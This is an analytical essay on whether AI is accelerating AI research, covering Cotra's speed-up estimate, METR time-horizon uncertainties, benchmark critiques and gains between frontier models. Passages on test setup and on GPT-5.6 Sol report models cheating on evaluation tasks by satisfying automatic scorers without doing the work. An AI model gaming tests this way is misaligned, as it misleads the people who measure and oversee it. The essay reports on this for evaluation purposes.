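If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that speedup in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and arrives at about tenfold.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Let s be the share of progress that came from algorithms before the speed-up, and A the factor by which overall progress has sped up. Algorithmic progress must then have sped up by

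x = 1 + (A − 1)/s

With training compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving sixfold, algorithms' share of overall progress, s, is 56%. Doubling the rate of overall progress without faster compute growth then requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

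The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must have risen by a factor of x², or 4 to 9.

The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI would need to speed up labour by a factor of around 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

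The first two steps give very different results depending on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The table applies them to several values, with s at 56%.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
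| 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

The top row is Ord's figure, with all of it credited to AI. The second row is METR's 1.9, with 80% of the increase credited to AI. The bottom row is the upper end of METR's interval.

The most doubtful assumption is that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic had twice as much compute as that rate would have provided, the 8 in the third row would fall to 4. Tadepalli's result therefore matters for Cotra's conclusion as well as for METR's 80%. Giving labour slightly more weight than compute, as Greenblatt's equation does (0.55 to 0.45), lowers the 8 only to about 6.

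Making every researcher ten times faster also achieves much more than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger group has to coordinate and some work can't start until other work has finished. Cotra compares the speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, so that they do everything faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up by hiring, however many people it hired.

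Her result is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the polls are too weak as evidence to confirm it. Kwa (2026) makes a more cautious estimate from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa finds under several economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This supports a large effect by mid-2026, but falls far short of showing a tenfold one.

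### If the speed-up compounds

Rodriguez describes an extreme version of compounding. In it, two years of progress at the old rate have just taken one year, and the same amount of progress next takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the steps continue forever, all those after the first add up to exactly twelve months. This is the feedback formula with each doubling taking half as long as the last, and it's roughly how a naive extrapolation such as Cotra's arrives at superintelligence within a year.

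Much weaker feedback would be hard to notice. The table starts in October 2026 and measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the old rate. In the two right-hand columns, each additional two years' worth of progress takes less time than the last.

| Months after October 2026 | Steeper line | Each step takes 10% less time | Each step takes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
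| 9 | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 12 | 2.0 years | 2.2 years | No limit |
| 24 | 4.0 years | 4.8 years | – |

The extreme version would be obvious by spring 2027, when Anthropic's best model would be about 15 AECI points above the steeper line. If steps took 10% less time, the gap would be less than 2 points in the spring and about 4 after a full year, smaller than the jump in the first table. One more unusually large training run could easily produce a gap of that size.

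The steeper line and the weaker feedback give almost the same forecast for the next model. A model released three months after its predecessor should gain about 7 points under either, compared with 4 under the old trend. The difference between the steeper line and the weaker feedback matters for forecasts of 2028.

AI could be speeding up its own development more and more even while the graph stayed straight, if ideas became harder to find at a matching rate. Cotra reasons that AI has to help researchers more every month just to keep progress at its new pace. METR can't rule out much faster progress within the next six months, and one reason it gives that its estimate may be too low is that there are signs some growth rates have recently risen again.

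### Has real work sped up as much?

All the evidence so far comes from tasks that a computer can grade. METR warns that the speed-up may be smaller on work with vaguer goals, and it gives the AECI's focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high. It also notes that benchmarks can understate the speed-up. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

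Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large and growing. He cited data that OpenAI and Google released on how often their models succeed at internal tasks. By his reading, the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons predicted from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

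Much of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the work, and those who know it well can be much faster. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten. A factor of ten would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold, and the remainder could reflect how much messier real work is.

A gap that stays the same size does not show how fast progress is. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter but doubled just as often, they would reach each milestone five doublings later, which is about 22 months at METR's 131-day doubling time.

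Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies. Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI changed its method when it updated the data in November. The tasks may also have changed, since staff choose what to give the models. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay level while ability rises.

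Naam's evidence also comes from companies other than Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up. METR found no comparable speed-up in OpenAI's capability scores, so Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if OpenAI's real-work horizon grew slowly. To test his claim at Anthropic, Naam would need data that the company hasn't published, and he criticises it for withholding that data.

### What the next year could settle

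Several models in a row, each further above the steeper line than the last and with no unusual growth in training compute, would be good evidence of compounding, but one more model above the line would not. The series should include internal models, because a company can hold back its best ones for months.

The share of research that AI leads can be compared with the AECI trend. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. If the AECI bends upward as Claude's share rises, the help is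 compounding, but if it stays on its straight line, the help is only making up for harder ideas or scarce compute.

OpenAI's progress offers another test of whether AI assistance or a late boost from reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up. If AI assistance caused it, OpenAI should see a second speed-up once its internal agents are as useful as Anthropic's. Its real-work horizon should also start to grow faster, provided that OpenAI keeps measuring it the same way.

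Anthropic's attempts to slow down will make its rate of progress harder to measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. At 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 3 points, nearly the whole difference after a year between the steeper line and the weaker feedback. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders would have to take the company's word for how much of any shortfall was deliberate.

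## How precisely can a new model be measured?

Even after METR has tested a model, the model's time horizon can be uncertain by several doublings. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

An interval spans log₂(upper/lower) doublings, which is 3.7 for Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for Mythos Preview. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, those intervals cover about 16 and 12 months of progress. The trend would add only half a doubling in the roughly two months between the two models' releases.

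### Why the upper limit is so high

To find a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Opus 4.6 completed many of the longest tasks, which take a person up to about 30 hours, so few tasks remain that can show where its success rate falls below one half.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, and the test also has ten 16-hour tasks. The table gives the horizon from METR's formula when the curve passes through both success rates.

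| 16-hour tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 38 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 420 hours |

Each extra success makes the curve flatter, so it crosses 50% much further to the right. With eight successes the curve would be level and never cross 50%.

METR's intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random redraws of the data. METR redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and fits a new curve each time. Redraws that leave out most of the long tasks the model failed produce very long horizons. Very low estimates are rarer because the model succeeded on many shorter tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.3 below it.

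Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was 14.5 hours at the time, to 8 or 20 hours. Running the same tasks more often would help little, because a seventh attempt at a task would mostly repeat the results of the first six. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

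METR had already encountered this problem with Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the upper limit was over 20 hours and that METR attributed this to limited data. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart three weeks later, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

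The narrower interval for Mythos Preview doesn't make its measurement more trustworthy. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies with the choice of tasks, assuming that METR's curve has the right shape. The upper limits of 55 and 66 hours are both beyond the longest task, where there are no results to check the curve against. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the day it published the Mythos result.

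### How METR's modelling choices change the estimate

In a March 2026 note, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and tested other reasonable choices. The mistake involved regularisation, a penalty on extreme values in a fit, which here penalised steep curves and made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results on them fix the curve at those lengths, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and raised 80% horizons, especially those of older models.

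Failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve. If Opus 4.6 had completed every short task, its 50% horizon would be about 25% lower and its 80% horizon would almost double, to over 2 hours. A few such failures matter so much because METR's fitting rule penalizes a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success ten times as much as one where it predicts 50%.

METR tried about ten other fits. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others made no assumption about the curve's exact shape. These alternatives lowered 50% horizons for recent models by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The fit that best predicted results on held-out task families used the same curve steepness for every model. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this fit works better than METR's usual method, and improved it further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time.

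METR is least sure about how long the tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The times for many of the longest-looking tasks are probably too high, so correcting them would lower the best models' horizons. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

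METR also estimated what the horizons would be if the human times contained no errors. It added random errors to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than the uncorrected estimate. The method is unreliable, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

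METR also recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

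| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the regularisation mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Higher |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for errors in human times | About 30% lower for the best models, with 0–60% possible | About 20% higher, with 0–50% possible |
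| Capping tasks at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Smaller change |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | Lower for most recent models |

These effects overlap, so adding them up would overstate their combined effect. Giving every model the same steepness lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over 8 hours, and correcting that version for errors in human times lowers it by only another 6%. When METR combined the corrections in different ways, its estimates ranged from about 5 to 8 hours, all inside the original interval but near its lower end. Based on the modelling alone, the published 12 hours is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

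### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The difference between two models can be more certain than either model's horizon. Write a model's measured horizon, in logarithms, as its true value plus two errors: s, which it shares with other models tested on the same tasks, and an error of its own. For models A and B,

measured A − measured B = (true A − true B) + (own error of A − own error of B)

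The shared error s cancels in the ratio of the two horizons. If the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have, both horizons are doubled and their ratio is unaffected.

How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' total errors. If each model's estimate has a standard error of one doubling, the standard error of the difference is √(2 − 2ρ) doublings. That is 1.4 doublings if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 0.6 if ρ is 0.8.

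METR calculates each model's interval separately, so two overlapping intervals don't mean that the models are equally good. A better comparison would fit both models to each resampled set of tasks and record the ratio of their horizons. Comparing results on individual tasks also helps. On four of the public RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Opus 4.6 was clearly better at those tasks, however long they take people.

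But the errors cancel only if they affect both models equally, and they don't near the top of the test. METR found that errors in human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but a substantial effect on Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6's horizon was 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's on all tasks, but with the public tasks removed it would be only about 1.5 times as long, assuming that Opus 4.5's horizon changed as little as most models' did. We can be confident that Opus 4.6 was better, but not that its horizon was at least twice as long.

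### Success half the time, or nearly always?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, objects to how people read METR's results. He considers a 50% success rate an arbitrary and low bar. He thinks the central problem with these systems is reliability, which a chart of tasks completed half the time doesn't show. He also rejects the idea that Mythos Preview "broke" the test, because the model still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success.

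METR's formula shows how much the bar matters. The horizon at success rate p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The same curve gives 5 minutes at 95% and about 20 seconds at 99%.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because the results would depend heavily on modelling choices and faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect model scores 98% and appears to have no 99% horizon. The 20-second figure for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on modelling choices. Using the same steepness for every model and correcting for errors in human times would raise it to about 2 minutes.

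The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's original paper. METR's correction for errors in human times reduces the ratio for Opus 4.6 to six. The published figures may therefore understate how reliable recent models are relative to their 50% horizons.

METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher levels. If so, Marcus's objection changes the dates more than the doubling time. A gap of five to ten times between the two horizons is 2.3 to 3.3 doublings, so models would reach a given task length at 80% about 10 to 14 months after reaching it at 50%. But this is an average over many models and may not hold for the next one. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models'. METR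 also has no measurements to test its expectation at 99%, where a company might let an AI work unsupervised.

### Test setup and budget

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each test task, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. A poor scaffold or too low a limit makes a model look weaker than it is. Cheating makes a model look stronger, so reviewers look for attempts in which the model satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

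A single time horizon doesn't show how results change with spending. In July 2026, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. People needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed, although METR calls that figure very uncertain.

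GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. An AI can therefore be good value on a small budget but not on a large one, so two testers who allow different amounts of spending could measure different gains between the same two models.

### Are the tasks and human times good enough?

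In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the choice of tasks is a more fundamental problem than the statistics. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can score, involve no other people or AI agents, rarely punish a single mistake, and take place in an environment that doesn't change on its own. METR's original paper scored tasks for "messiness" based on 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

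Newer evidence supports him on the level of ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR itself found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

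Unrealistic tasks distort the slope of the trend only if the gap between tests and real work changes over time, as Naam argues it has at OpenAI. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels.

Witkin also criticises the human completion times. For the original 97 HCAST tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers it had found mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more for the same task. Witkin considers the sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general.

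Hourly pay gave people a reason to work slowly, which METR partly offset with bonuses. The person who completed a task fastest received a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. At $75 an hour, the bonus on a task averaging four hours was $300, while an extra hour of work earned $75. But people with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to take their time.

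Slow workers would lengthen every horizon without changing the doubling time, unless the error grew with task length. Suppose the times for the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be and the times for short tasks are accurate. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours would then be 6.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be about 15% longer.

ErnestScribbler points to a possible error in the other direction. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. Outsiders can't test this without data that METR hasn't released. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its times. Including them raises horizons by 28–47%, which mostly shifts the trend line up rather than changing its slope.

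The criticism most likely to affect the slope is that some tasks have public solutions. Witkin notes that about a third of the full HCAST collection has solutions online, which models may have memorised. Newer models have had more chances to train on these solutions, so memorisation could make progress look faster than it is. METR's comparison with private tasks is reassuring for most models. But METR counts only 28 of its 157 current HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than Witkin's third, so some tasks it treats as private may still have answers online.

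### Longer tasks, less certain times

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest measurements, which use a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours), and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The previous tasks could only measure much shorter horizons.

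The update also covers work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support part of Witkin's criticism, since a model can have a 40-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers and still be poor at deciding what to work on.

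Adding longer tasks gives the test some that strong models fail, but the time people need for those tasks is harder to check. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it. METR therefore has to estimate more of these times, and its own analysis found such estimates less accurate than timing people.

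Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty. On METR's previous set, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally easy for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also barely rises between, say, 40 and 160 hours on the new tasks, the next model's horizon could double twice from a small improvement in ability.

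## How large have the steps between frontier models been?

A model that sets a new record on METR's time horizon has typically beaten the previous record by about a quarter. Some records were only a few per cent longer than the last, while two models doubled the horizon within two months.

The expected gain between two models, in doublings, is the number of days between their releases divided by the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, so with METR's 131-day doubling time the expected gain was 73/131, or 0.56 doublings. The horizon actually rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of log₂(719/293), or 1.3 doublings. The step was therefore 0.74 doublings larger than expected, which is more than three months of progress at the trend rate.

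The next table does the same for 13 models that set a record. GPT-5.2 held the record between the two Claude models, so the rise from one to the other appears as two steps. METR's old and new tasks give different horizons for the same model, so each step compares two models on the same tasks. The expected gain uses METR's doubling time since 2023 on those tasks, which is 165 days for the old tasks and 131 for the new ones. The horizons for 2023 and 2024 come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that collects METR's results. The 2025 horizons on the old tasks come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the horizons on the new tasks come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's current data file.

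| Model | Released | Horizon | Days since last record | Doublings gained | Doublings expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 237 | 0.65 | 1.44 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 189 | 0.11 | 1.15 | −1.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.7 min | 38 | 1.02 | 0.23 | +0.79 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22 min | 84 | 0.23 | 0.51 | −0.27 |
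| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (new start) | Feb 2025 | 56 min | – | – | – | – |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min | 51 | 0.75 | 0.31 | +0.44 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 109 min | 84 | 0.21 | 0.51 | −0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 114 min | 27 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 min | 2 | 0.28 | 0.01 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 min | 104 | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min | 5 | 0.74 | 0.03 | +0.71 |
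| Claude Opus 4.5 (new tasks) | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 17 | 0.27 | 0.13 | +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 56 | 1.02 | 0.43 | +0.60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 61 | 0.54 | 0.47 | +0.07 |

The last column shows how much the residual changed from one record to the next, calculated from unrounded values. The table leaves out the records set between o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon rose by 1.3 doublings over those five months, compared with an expected 1.0.

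The median gain is 0.33 doublings, after a median wait of 56 days. The middle seven gains run from 0.23 to 0.74. Differences from the trend have a standard deviation of about 0.56 doublings, so a typical difference is larger than a typical gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 beat the trend by the most, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fell short of it by the most.

Some of these surprises are weak evidence of a jump in ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the horizon from 9 to 19 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI. It was only 1.7 ECI points above GPT-4o in the scores accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which is about a third of a doubling by Epoch's rule of thumb. Opus 4.5 looks surprising partly because it came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon was 1.07 doublings above that of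 GPT-5, which came out 109 days earlier, and this gain was 0.41 doublings more than expected.

The two low results at the start have a different cause. One trend for the whole period since 2023 is too fast for the years before reasoning models and too slow for the years after. On METR's trends since 2024, which have doubling times of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new, the nine steps from o3 onwards should add up to 4.0 doublings, and they add up to 4.2. But a single step still misses the faster trend by about 0.4 doublings, so the steps are not much more regular than they were on the trend since 2023.

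Part of the irregularity is measurement error. When METR reran its old tasks on new testing software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The gap between them grew from 0.4 doublings to 1.1, although neither model had changed.

### Releases that set no record

Every gain in the table is positive, because a model has to beat the previous record to appear there. The next frontier model may not. These five didn't:

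| Model | Released | Horizon | Record at the time | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 94 min (o3) | −0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 39 min | 94 min (o3) | −1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 122 min | 138 min (GPT-5) | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 12.0 h (Opus 4.6) | −0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 12.0 h (Opus 4.6) | −1.07 |

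The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure comes from *tdko's Shortform*, a page of forum comments, where the poster found it worse than expected given how good the model otherwise was. GPT-5.4 fell slightly short even of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Adding these five models to the 13 record-setters lowers the median gain from 0.33 doublings to 0.25.

Counting only records also favours overestimates. If several models have similar ability, the one whose horizon METR happens to overestimate is the most likely to set the record, and the next model then has to beat an inflated figure.

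Other models, including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, are missing because METR never published a horizon for them. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes tests that inform risk assessments, so it warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models.

The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how its cheating on some tasks is scored. According to Metavert, METR's June 2026 report gave about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Relative to Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, these are changes of −0.6, +2.0 and more than +3.9 doublings. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

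### Was GPT-5 a small step?

Many people thought GPT-5 was a small step when it came out in August 2025. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called the release uneventful. The launch gave its author no reason to change any of the points in an essay drafted a couple of weeks earlier about what AI still lacked. GPT-5 automatically selected whether to use long reasoning on a question, and by many accounts the selection was often wrong.

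Whether the measured step was small depends on the model chosen for comparison. The next table uses METR's old tasks throughout.

| GPT-5 compared with | Days between releases | Doublings gained | Doublings expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 877 | 4.68 | 5.32 |
| o3 | 113 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4 | 29 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The most useful comparison is with o3, OpenAI's previous record-setter, and it puts GPT-5 very close to the trend. GPT-5 is even closer on the new tasks, where it gained 0.82 doublings and the trend predicted 0.86. The ECI rose by 3.2 points from o3 to GPT-5. A trend of 14 points a year would have given 4.3, so GPT-5 was about a month behind on that measure.

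Because of its name, people were likely to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, but o3 had already reached 4.1 of the 4.7 doublings between them. This fits Ho and colleagues' suggestion that the releases in between had made GPT-5 feel less new.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 fell nearly two doublings short of that. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but without any very large jumps.

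### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview is almost exactly on the trend in the table of records, but it scored far above the trend on Anthropic's own index, the AECI. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate.

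Nine days later Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the same line and about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview.

Anthropic estimated how much progress had sped up by fitting one slope before a chosen release and another after it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the estimate depends strongly on which release is chosen. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

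Both of the later slopes end at the same high score, but one covers 134 days and the other covers 61. An extra 5.8 points adds about 16 points a year to the slope over 134 days and about 35 points a year over 61 days. Mythos Preview is the last point in both slopes, so neither reflects what happened after it.

Extrapolating from such a short trend gives extreme results. Forecasting AI Futures assumed a speed-up of about three times, roughly the middle of the range, with horizons doubling every month. At that rate, models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. The essay called this scenario unlikely, and METR's November results put the horizon at about one working week, roughly eight doublings short of five years.

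The same essay converted the AECI jump into a time horizon of 87 hours. METR later measured 17.4 hours, just beyond what its tasks could reliably measure. METR's time horizons at 80% success fit Anthropic's index better.

| Step | Doublings expected | Gained at 50% success | Gained at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 0.47 | 0.54 | 1.41 |

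Over the two steps together, the horizon rose by 1.8 doublings at 50% success and 1.9 at 80%, against an expected 1.0. The totals are similar, but the jump came with Opus 4.6 at 50% and with Mythos Preview at 80%. In February, a reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that at 80% success Opus 4.6 lies more or less on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Another comment there said that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% figures. The 80% figures are uncertain too, but they match the AECI better, since only Mythos Preview's step was out of the ordinary there.

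The cause of Mythos Preview's jump is still unsettled. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who reported no significant help from the AI models of the time, but it kept the details secret. Greenblatt suspected a larger or better pretraining run and guessed, based on Anthropic's total compute, that it took around 10²⁷ operations. Forecasting AI Futures points out that a run of that size would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend. It would therefore explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models had used less compute than the trend. Kaplan later said that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which also makes Greenblatt's guess look high, though Mythos Preview could be an exception.

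Opus 4.7's ordinary score is some evidence that Mythos Preview's advantage came from its size. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus tier. If its advantage had come from a method that works equally well at any size, Opus 4.7 should have shared more of it, unless the method was developed too late to use in Opus 4.7's training.

AI assistance probably matters more for Mythos Preview's successors than for the model itself. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress about 1.75 times. Anthropic estimated a smaller speedup because it thought doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Opus 4.7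 came too soon after Mythos Preview to test either estimate, although staff had probably been using Mythos Preview for some time before it was announced.

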